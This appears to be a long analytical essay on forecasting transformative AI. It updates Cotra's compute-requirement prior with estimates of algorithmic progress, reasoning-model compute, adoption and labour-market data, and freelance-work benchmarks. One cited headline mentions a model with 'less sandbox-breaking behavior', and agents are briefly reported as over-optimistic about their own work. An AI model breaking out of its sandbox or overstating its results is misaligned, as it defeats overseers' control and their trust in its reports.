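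This number is sensitive to the choice of models. Estimates for individual model families ranged from 4x to 20x, or from 1x to 50x with statistical error included. The 20x came from LLaMA 3.1, where k was unusually low. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this result but couldn't identify what was wrong. When they looked only at the models with the best algorithms for their time, the central estimate rose to 9x.

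The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. For each level of an index of model capability, the post fits a line over time through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median improvement across levels between 2023 and 2025 was 16x a year, and a weighted average gave 60x. The forecast for the following year was about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

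These rates don't belong in the formula above. Applied to 2020–2025, even 16x would multiply Grok 4's compute by a million. They measure how little a developer needs to spend to reach a level that someone else reached first. That developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation) without having to train the larger one. The cut point depends on what the largest runs can do with the best methods of their day, which probably improves more slowly. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 6x estimate because of this problem.

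Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got the lowest recent estimate of algorithmic progress, about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. They retrained small models with individual innovations removed and extrapolated the results to larger scales. Most of the gain came from the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, to Transformers, the design today's language models use.

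The Transformer dates from 2017, so a distribution stated for 2020 algorithms already includes it. A forecaster who applies an average rate from 2012 to 2023 to the years after 2020 therefore counts part of the Transformer's efficiency gain twice. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can also badly distort the estimated rate. In their example, a series of ever-larger Transformers all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers.

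### Two checks on the rate

The conversion may also be wrong for Grok 4, because it multiplies xAI's compute by the whole industry's algorithmic gain, and xAI may not have had all of the methods behind that gain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect xAI lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 have the same score, 2.51. Epoch AI puts o3 at less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6e25 FLOP, so Grok 4 used at least eight times as much compute for the same score.

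One way around this is to ignore the 2025 model's physical compute and estimate its equivalent compute from its score. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65. Dividing the difference by k gives 6.25, and exp(6.25) is about 500. By this measure, GPT-5 performs like a model trained with GPT-4's recipe on 500 times GPT-4's compute, or about 1e28 FLOP in 2023 terms. Converting to 2020 terms, at 3x per year for three years, gives about 3e29 FLOP. Using the highest and lowest values of k among the three LLaMA families gives a range of 1e29 to 3e30. However, this check extends a slope measured on LLaMA models to a scale that nobody has tried.

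The other check combines known improvements. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scales to correcting an early mistake about how to balance model size against data, and a factor of 2.6 to a group of smaller changes. They also cite rough figures of up to 3 for better data, 1.7 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 10 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

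Multiplied together, these come to nearly 500x, or about 3.5x a year over five years, which would make Grok 4's 5e26 equivalent to about 2.4e29. This estimate may be too high, because some of the smaller changes predate 2020 and because improvements overlap. In Gundlach's experiments, changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7x gave only 7.9x together. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out improvements that laboratories have kept secret.

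Both checks put the cut between the 3x and 6x rows of the table, closer to 3x. A cut there removes about 35% of the example prior.

### Crox's report card

In 2025, John Crox evaluated the growth assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, published by Open Philanthropy. The report built on Cotra's framework and added the effect of AI systems automating AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but Epoch AI's data showed 10.7x.

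Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute. Their largest error was on algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. That error accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a log scale. They also left out the lengthening of training runs, which was a smaller error.

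Crox reran Davidson's model with the newer growth rates and a higher estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate. These changes moved the model's estimated date for full automation from around 2040 to around 2030.

A forecaster who corrects only the cut point and not the growth rate will get the sign of the update wrong. Faster algorithmic progress means that the failures so far have ruled out more, which raises the median requirement, but it also means that developers are closer to that median and approaching it faster. With the example prior, the rate of algorithmic progress that removes the most probability therefore also gives the earliest date. At Cotra's rate, the updated median is 4.6 OOM above the 2025 frontier, and developers reach it in about five and a half years if physical compute keeps growing at the 5x a year that Epoch AI reports for frontier language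 models. With the same growth in physical compute, algorithmic progress of 3x a year gives a gap of 3.5 OOM that closes in three years, and 6x a year gives a gap of 2.9 OOM that closes in two.

### Do the gains carry over to unsolved tasks?

All these rates measure how fast the compute needed has fallen for things that models have already done. The conversion assumes that the requirement for TAI has fallen equally fast, which nobody can measure until a transformative model exists.

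Cotra thought that the compute needed for TAI had probably fallen more slowly than the compute needed for narrow benchmarks, because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark that they can run every day but can only make progress toward TAI through such proxies. She also thought that TAI might need several partly independent skills, such as vision, language and motor control, and that improving one might not help with the others.

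Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite, that researchers have already found most of the compute savings on easy tasks, such as matching the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, while hard tasks leave room for more. On that view, AlexNet was a bad guide to harder tasks because matching it was easy, and estimated rates of compute savings differ by an order of magnitude depending on task difficulty.

The record since 2020 supports Alexander's view on speed and weakens Cotra's worry about narrow benchmarks, because Ho and colleagues measured progress across 38 of them. But a computer can mark most of the 38 quickly, which is the property that concerned her. Ho and colleagues note that their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning and that benchmarks often lack realism. An improvement that helps a model solve competition problems may help it less with running a laboratory or a company.

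However, algorithmic gains may grow with scale, in which case measurements on small models understate how much of the range the largest runs have tested. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9x at a modest level of performance and 29x at a higher level, and they extrapolated it to 352x at 2023 compute levels. Ho and colleagues thought it possible that compute requirements were falling faster at 1e25 FLOP than at 1e21, but had too little data to test this. The effect may be modest after 2020, because Gundlach and colleagues found that most changes since the Transformer help about equally at every scale.

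A forecaster who doubts that all of the measured gain carries over to TAI can count only a share of it, on a log scale. If half of a 3x yearly gain carries over, the cut falls from 1.2e29 to 8e27 FLOP and removes 22% of the example prior instead of 32%. If half of a 6x gain carries over, the cut falls from 4e30 to about 4.4e28 FLOP, which is 0.6 standard deviations below the median, and removes 28% instead of 46%. Whether half or all of the gain carries over therefore matters about as much as whether the gain is 3x or 6x.

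Someone who can't choose among the cut points can average over them. Giving the table's four rows equal weight removes 27% of the example prior and produces a graded cut. Before rescaling, a requirement of 1e26 keeps none of its probability, one of 1e28 keeps half, and one of 1e30 keeps three quarters. Uncertainty about algorithms is therefore another reason for a graded cut, in addition to the one Cotra gives.

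### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

Until about 2024, it made sense to describe a language model's training compute with a single FLOP figure, because nearly all of it went into pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that most models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that shapes the model's behaviour. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model. Its post-training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a grader rewards successful attempts.

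Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. That is how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less compute.

The same FLOP count can now describe very different models. A run that spends 99% of its compute on pre-training and one that spends half on reinforcement learning might both total 5e26 FLOP, but if the first doesn't produce transformative AI, that is only weak evidence that the second won't. This matters especially for Cotra's longer-horizon anchors, whose compute estimates depend on how long a model must act before it learns whether it did well. Pre-training gives feedback on every token, so it tests those anchors only indirectly. Reinforcement learning on tasks that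 take hours is much closer to what they describe. But a 1e26-FLOP model with a 100-to-1 ratio of pre-training to post-training compute had received only about 1e24 FLOP of post-training of any kind.

Post-training compute has been catching up quickly with pre-training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it grows tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to parity in eight months. Epoch AI expected this rapid growth to end within about a year, because by then tripling post-training compute would mean nearly tripling the whole budget.

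Compute spent while answering can also substitute for training compute. A reasoning model does better partly because it generates a long chain of working for each question, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the model behind the tenfold saving costs much more to use. A requirement stated in training FLOP therefore depends on how much compute the model may use per answer. Cotra assumed a fixed figure of about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, which developers can now exceed on a hard problem by letting the model think longer or by running many copies.

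Benchmark scores from 2025 show this effect. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the best scores rose during 2025 from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. These gains came largely without bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 a year after that. With their k of 0.168, this is equivalent to effective compute growing 8x a year and then 60x a year. I doubt that either pre-training or its algorithms sped up that much. More likely, post-training and longer answers raised the scores, and the formula wrongly counts the gain as growth in effective compute because it includes only training FLOP.

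The 3x rate comes from pre-training up to 2023 and leaves reasoning out, so a forecaster who uses it could reasonably add a factor of 10 for reasoning. That would raise the cut from 1.2e29 to 1.2e30 and remove 41% of the example prior. The 6x rate comes from benchmark scores that include reasoning models, so adding the same factor there would count reasoning twice.

It has become unclear which compute belongs to a training run. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. Training-run totals leave out experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI projected OpenAI's total research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, compared with under $500 million for GPT-4.5's final training run. Those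 experiments improved training methods, so the algorithmic gain already includes their value, and adding their FLOP to the cut point would count them twice.

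## Would we know if an existing model were already enough?

Algorithmic progress of 3x a year puts the largest run of 2025 at 1.2e29 FLOP, and a hard cut there removes 32% of the example prior. The cut assumes that people would already have noticed a transformation if the requirement were any lower. But they might not have, because companies adopt new tools slowly and nobody may yet know how to get the best out of an existing model.

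Let P be the prior probability that the requirement lies below the cut, and q the chance that a transformation would be visible by now if it did. There are two ways to have seen no transformation so far. Either the requirement is above the cut, with probability 1 − P, or it is below the cut and the effects are not yet visible, with probability P(1 − q). These add up to 1 − Pq, so Bayes' rule gives

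probability left below the cut = P(1 − q) ÷ (1 − Pq)

The table applies this to the example prior, with P = 0.32.

| q | Left below the cut | New median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard cut) | 0% | 4e32 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 3e32 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 6e31 |
| 0.2 | 27% | 2e31 |
| 0 (no update) | 32% | 1e31 |

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 removes another 15 percentage points, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes only 4. So a forecaster needs to know whether q is closer to 0.5 or 0.9, but can ignore the difference between 0.95 and 1.

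Three things must happen before anyone sees a transformation. A developer must train a model that uses the compute well, someone must work out how to draw out its abilities, and the effects must appear where people are looking. If the chances of these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, q is only about 0.65, and 14% of the probability stays below the cut.

### The efficient-markets argument

Cotra justified a high q with what she called an "efficient markets" argument. In 2020 she applied it mostly to training runs nobody had tried, assuming that some company would have paid for them if they could produce TAI. Companies have since paid for runs of that size, so the remaining question is whether they would recognise and sell a sufficient model once they had one.

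AI companies have strong reasons to find out whether an existing model is already enough. A model that could do most office work would be worth trillions of dollars a year in wages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models of roughly similar strength, so if one of them overlooked such an ability, a competitor would probably find it. Their customers also try the models on almost every kind of work that involves a computer.

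But markets have overlooked uses of existing models before. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 but did not release ChatGPT, a simple chat interface to a descendant of that model, until November 2022. The models improved in between, but most of the public did not know they wanted a chatbot until they could use one.

Employment figures may also be a poor measure of the effects. Cotra noted that automating some share of today's labour reduces employment by much less than that share, because new technology creates new work. Machines now do most of the labour that people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, yet most adults still have jobs.

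She also expected substantial automation without transformative AI. In 2020 she thought it likely that networks trained with methods close to those of the time could automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour, or make it much more efficient, in areas such as customer service, routine coding and the work of personal assistants. She would therefore have predicted AI that is useful in these jobs in 2026 even if transformative AI required 1e35 FLOP.

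### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for a long delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and argue that people and institutions limit how fast adoption happens. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around electric power and retrained their workers.

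If AI follows the same path, q could be low even for a model that is several years old. How much this matters depends on the definition of TAI. A sufficient model could go unused for twenty years and still count under Epoch AI's definition, but a model whose effects took twenty years to arrive would not be transformative under Cotra's. Slow adoption therefore gives a forecaster who uses Cotra's definition much less reason to lower q.

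Even with rapid adoption, growth figures would lag. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* calculates that, with software as useful per FLOP as the brain and hardware at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, economic growth would exceed 30% a year if the world reinvested about 45% of its output in computing hardware. No economy could redirect that much of its output in a year or two, because the chip factories and power stations needed do not exist.

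### Undrawn abilities and the wrong data

Developers and users keep finding new ways to get more out of models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one such method, used on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of real freelance jobs. AI agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so the testers added a second agent that opens each file and criticises it as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The testers also raised the budget from at most $30 a job to $50 for most models and $150 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

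The best score rose from 4.2% to 15.8% of jobs, partly because of these changes and partly because the newer models were better. The published scores do not separate the two effects.

A forecaster who lowers q because existing models may have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet can count the same future discoveries twice. Finding a way to get more from the same compute is algorithmic progress, and the forecast already assumes that effective compute will grow threefold or sixfold a year, partly because of such discoveries.

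The exception is an ability that a model should have had with the methods of the base year. Cotra's requirement for 2020 allows for optimisation techniques that researchers could design with a few years of effort, and assumes they have the necessary data and training environments. A company that uses 5e26 FLOP to train on the wrong data has used enough compute in her sense without really testing the requirement.

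Such a shortage is plausible for some kinds of work. According to *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, developers are unlikely to run out of data in general, but it is more likely that some essential tasks will depend on scarce, high-quality data. If AI could do 90% of the work in a profession and had no data for the rest, human workers would still limit how much the profession produced. This seems to me a better reason than slow adoption for doubting a high q, because waiting or advertising would not reveal an ability the model lacks.

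### Withheld and restricted models

Anthropic now sells its strongest model in two versions. Anybody can use Fable 5.2, but its safeguards redirect most biology research tasks to an older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it for biology research.

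These restrictions matter because a model can also qualify as transformative by greatly speeding up research on some other technology, and biology is an obvious candidate. If Mythos could greatly speed up biological research, most biologists couldn't find out. But Anthropic and the organisations it has approved could, and they would have little reason to keep quiet about a cure for a major disease.

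Developers also have models that outsiders cannot use. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model "well below" its own researchers and engineers in automated AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later assessed a newer internal model. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9x, and possibly by up to 3x. thezvi thinks Anthropic is playing down the significance of this. Even 3x is well short of the more than tenfold speed-up Cotra had in mind, so withheld models should lower q only slightly.

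### Older runs give stronger evidence

Using a single q for GPT-4, Grok-3 and OpenAI's newest flagship makes little sense, because they have been out for different lengths of time. GPT-4 came out three years and eight months ago and Grok-3 came out 21 months ago. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the flagship's release to 17 November 2026.

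Suppose that half of all sufficient models would have visible effects within h years of release, and half of the rest within another h years. After t years, the chance is

q = 1 − 0.5^(t/h)

GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP is equivalent to about 5e26 in 2020 terms, assuming 3x algorithmic progress a year, and 14% of the example prior lies below that. Another 17% lies between GPT-4's level and the cut at 1.2e29, which Grok-3 roughly reached. The table uses GPT-4's age for the lower part of the range and Grok-3's age for the upper part.

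| Half of the effects visible within | q below GPT-4's level | q from there to Grok-3's level | Left below the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.92 | 0.70 | 8% |
| 2 years | 0.72 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 5 years | 0.40 | 0.22 | 24% |

Newer runs add very little under this rule. If a company released a model six months ago that was trained with 1e27 FLOP, the cut point would move up to about 7e29, covering another 7% of the example prior. With a two-year half-life, q for that part of the range is only 0.16, so the run would remove about one of those 7 percentage points.

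The half-life is a guess, and it is the same for all effects, even though some markets react within months and a direct test of a model's abilities takes only days or weeks.

### What companies have gained so far

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Most firms still report no use, though some of those firms may have employees who use it. A firm that uses AI once also counts the same as one that uses it all day.

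Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect, however small, on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. The survey relies on managers' own estimates, which are hard to trust for small effects, but managers would notice a model that could replace most of their office staff.

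Software is the most useful industry to look at, because programmers adopted AI early and software needs no factories. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

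Slow adoption doesn't explain this result well, since the programmers had already adopted the tools. Other work, such as deciding what to build, checking it and finding customers, probably kept much of the extra code from being released. A model that could do most cognitive work would do much of that work too. The gap between code and releases is therefore evidence that the models in the study weren't enough, though it is weaker evidence about later models.

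Freelance work should show effects sooner than ordinary employment, because a client who no longer needs freelancers can stop posting jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings in 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Entry-level postings then fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

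Some of these large changes may have other causes, such as weaker demand or clients moving to other platforms. AI-related work has also grown. Huxiu reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90%, though average income per contract fell 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the impression that AI creates work for freelancers, so their figures deserve some caution.

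Layoffs are a weaker signal. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts were about 1% of the six-month total. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may avoid mentioning AI when it was the cause.

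### Revenue and growth

AI companies' revenue looks much more like the start of a transformation. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these figures are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion.

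That is still only about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 1% in about two years. Revenue also understates the benefit to customers, who presumably value the models at more than they pay for them.

The growth in revenue shows that people are finding valuable uses for the models, which fits the idea that a transformation has begun and most of its effects have yet to arrive. But it also weakens the case for slow adoption. Customers have tripled their spending in a year on models that cannot yet do most jobs, and they would presumably buy a sufficient model at least as quickly. I think the second point is stronger, so revenue growth should raise q overall.

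Economy-wide statistics show almost nothing unusual. World output has been growing at a little over 3% a year, or about 12% in total since GPT-4's release. US labour productivity grew by roughly 2% in 2025, better than in most of the 2010s but within the normal range. AI may account for some of the improvement, along with other causes such as changes in the mix of workers and investment.

### Giving models whole jobs

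A tester can find out what a model can do without waiting for companies to adopt it. The best test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety runs with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, product designs, animations and data analysis, with a total price of about $144,000. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

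Each AI agent gets the client's original brief and files. For each project, three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent passed 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, gives the ranking on 10 November:

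| Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% |

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, so the company's best score more than doubled in about ten weeks. The Center for AI Safety says the top score has been doubling every three months. This cannot continue for long, because one more doubling would bring the top score to 83%.

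The Center for AI Safety found in July that the agents were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take a person longer. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. This suggests that the models lack particular skills, as we'd expect if developers have trained them on plenty of data for some kinds of work and little for others.

Human evaluators also turned out to be necessary. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The judge ranked the models well but often missed faults visible only after opening the files in professional software. Automation rates based on AI grading could be too high by a similar factor.

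A pass rate of 41.3% on the RLI does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, projects that need direct contact with clients, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the RLI and two similar tests and argues that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. The tasks are relatively self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is.

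Epoch AI has tested this more directly by giving models its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the points.

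Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, and Epoch's staff may judge their own kind of work more harshly than a typical employer would. But Fable 5.2 did well on freelance projects and still fell short here, which supports Brand and Burnham's point about self-contained tasks.

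Some experienced users are more impressed. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes the model as "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It notes that this definition excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. The author asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year with no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, using public agendas from 201 local governments. It will take up to a year to find out whether that was a good business, which is an example of why q is lower for new models.

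### Are existing models transformative?

Existing models are clearly not enough by the growth test. If GPT-4 had been transformative in Cotra's sense, the world economy would have to double by about 2027, and it has grown by about 12% so far. If the compute requirement were below GPT-4's level, I would put q, the probability that we would know by now, at about 0.9. It should be lower for the 2025 training runs because even very fast growth would take time to build up, although we would expect some sign of it in investment and productivity by now.

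The share of cognitive work is a closer call. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites an estimate that people could do nearly 40% of US jobs entirely remotely, and these jobs account for a disproportionate share of output. If AI could do 41% of all remote work, it would cover about 16% of US jobs. If it could do 41% of the work in the 23 Upwork categories that the RLI covers and none in the other 41, it could do about 15% of remote work, or about 6% of US jobs. Both estimates are crude, since the categories differ in size and some excluded work, such as customer service, may be easier to automate. But both are well below most cognitive work, let alone most work.

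By this test, existing models still aren't enough, but the best model now fails 58.7% of the RLI's projects, down from 97.5% a year ago. A forecaster who defines TAI by what AI could do if widely deployed may have to revisit the question within months, while the result of the growth test will probably stay the same for longer.

Direct tests make q higher for recent models than their age alone would suggest. If a publicly available model could already do most cognitive work, we would expect it to pass nearly all of the RLI and meet Epoch's standard. But the tests cannot show whether a different run, with the same compute and better data, would have passed. That doubt is smaller for GPT-4's level of compute than for the largest runs, because several developers have reached that level and had years to experiment with it.

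For the definition based on what AI could do, I would therefore use a q of about 0.85 below GPT-4's level and 0.65 from there to the cut. These values are judgements informed by the direct tests and by how quickly customers have bought existing models. With the example prior, they reduce the probability below the cut from 32% to about 11%, as would a single q of about 0.74.

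## Where should the removed probability go?

A hard cut at 1.2e29 FLOP removes 32% of the example prior, and rescaling then spreads that probability over all higher requirements in proportion to their prior probabilities. About 13 of the 32 percentage points go to requirements up to 3 OOM above the cut, and about 18 go to requirements beyond that. Those 18 include 7 points for requirements above 1e35 FLOP, whose probability rises from 16% to 23%.

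GPT-4 and its successors have turned out to be useful in a great deal of office work, so it is strange for the forecaster to respond by becoming more confident that TAI needs nearly a million times as much compute as those models used.

Proportional rescaling is correct if the only news is that nobody has built TAI yet. A run at 1.2e29 would fail whether TAI requires 1e30 or 1e36, so the failure doesn't change the odds between them, just as not finding her phone in the tent didn't change the camper's odds between the car and the trail.

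Suppose she has now emptied the tent, which leaves a 60% chance that the phone is in the car and a 40% chance that it is on the trail. She then hears a faint ringing. She would have a 90% chance of hearing the phone if it were in the car and a 30% chance if it were on the trail. That threefold difference raises the car's probability from 60% to 82%.

What existing models can do is like the ringing. Let w be the probability that truncation gives to requirements within 3 OOM of the cut, and let k be how many times likelier the models' partial success is if the requirement lies in that range than if it lies beyond. Then

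new probability within 3 OOM = k × w ÷ (k × w + 1 − w)

For the example prior, w is 42.5%.

| k | Within 3 OOM of the cut | Above 1e35 FLOP | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (truncation only) | 42% | 23% | 4e32 |
| 1.5 | 53% | 19% | 9e31 |
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 4e31 |
| 3 | 69% | 13% | 2e31 |
| 5 | 79% | 9% | 1e31 |

With a factor of three, the median is slightly higher than its value before any update, 1e31. With a factor of five, partial success exactly cancels the effect of the failures on the median. If effective compute grows 15x a year (5x from physical compute and 3x from algorithms), developers reach the truncated median in three years and the factor-of-three median in a little under two.

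The table's boundary at 3 OOM is artificial, because a requirement just inside it gets three times the boost of one just outside.

### A trillion times more compute

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, objected to a similar cliff. His post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* asks how likely it is that somebody could have built TAI with the ideas of 2020 if that year's computers had been a trillion times more powerful. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP, so a comparable project could then have used about 1e35.

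He described five projects that developers might have tried:

- OmegaStar would scale up AlphaStar, whose network was ten times smaller than a honeybee's brain, and train it on many games at once.
- A second project would scale up GPT-3 several generations, to a "GPT-7", and have copies of the model work together.
- Crystal Nights would rerun evolution in a simulated world, starting with small brains.
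- Skunkworks would search for engineering designs in detailed simulations. Kokotajlo's precedent was a spacecraft antenna that researchers had evolved by computer. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair that a contractor had designed conventionally.
- Neuromorph would simulate a human brain, filling in unknown wiring at random within the limits of biology.

Only one project has to work. If each had an independent 30% chance, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. But the chances are not independent, because a shortage of good training data could cause several projects to fail together. Kokotajlo's answer was 90%, which he said already allowed for humility. He also worked through the consequences of 80% for more cautious readers.

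Kokotajlo held a ruler to Cotra's graph and measured her median as roughly 1e35 FLOP, so her distribution implied about a 50% probability that the requirement is below that. Raising this to 80% means moving 30 percentage points from above 1e35 to below it. If a forecaster spreads those points in proportion to the existing probability below 1e35, 18 of them go below the old 30% mark, which becomes the 48% mark. In Cotra's forecast, the old 30% mark corresponded to a date a little after 2040, so her median would move about ten years earlier.

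Kokotajlo thought even this was too conservative, because proportional rescaling leaves an implausible drop at 1e35. It multiplies every probability below that point by 1.6 and every probability above it by 0.4, so a requirement just below 1e35 becomes four times as likely as one just above. With his own answer of 90%, it becomes nine times as likely. But 1e35 is only the number that happened to be in the question. Someone confident that 1e35 would be enough must think most of the projects would also work with somewhat less, so their distribution should start to taper off before 1e35. That puts more probability on low requirements and makes the median date even earlier.

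Nobody can run the five projects, which weakens the argument. The thought experiment also assumes that compute is the main obstacle. OmegaStar would learn from games, and Kokotajlo had to argue that the skills it learned would transfer to useful work.

Kokotajlo suggested that people who agreed about 1e35 FLOP should debate 1e29 instead, which was roughly where he expected a language model to pass human level at predicting text. Assuming algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the largest training runs of 2025 reached 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. They did not produce TAI, which counts against confidence in 1e29, but the resulting models are much more capable than we would expect if TAI required 1e40.

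### Why Cotra's dates moved closer

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, even though two more years without TAI should by themselves have made it slightly later. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and she gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

In odds, the 2036 figure went from 0.18 to 0.54. Cotra pointed out that this implied that what she had seen and thought since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. She listed the reasons roughly in order of importance:

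1. She had lowered the bar. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because the faster progress that followed would soon produce the rest.
2. She no longer thought the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Training that ability had been her main reason for expecting long horizons, and long horizons are expensive.
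3. She added an explicit anchor for simply scaling language models up to roughly the size of a brain.
4. Spending and research would probably accelerate as AI became profitable, whereas her report had extended steady trends.
5. Deep learning had kept scaling without hitting a wall. Her 2020 model had already given an 80% chance that it would, so this added little.
6. Models had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted. She was unsure how much this should count.
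7. Compute in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

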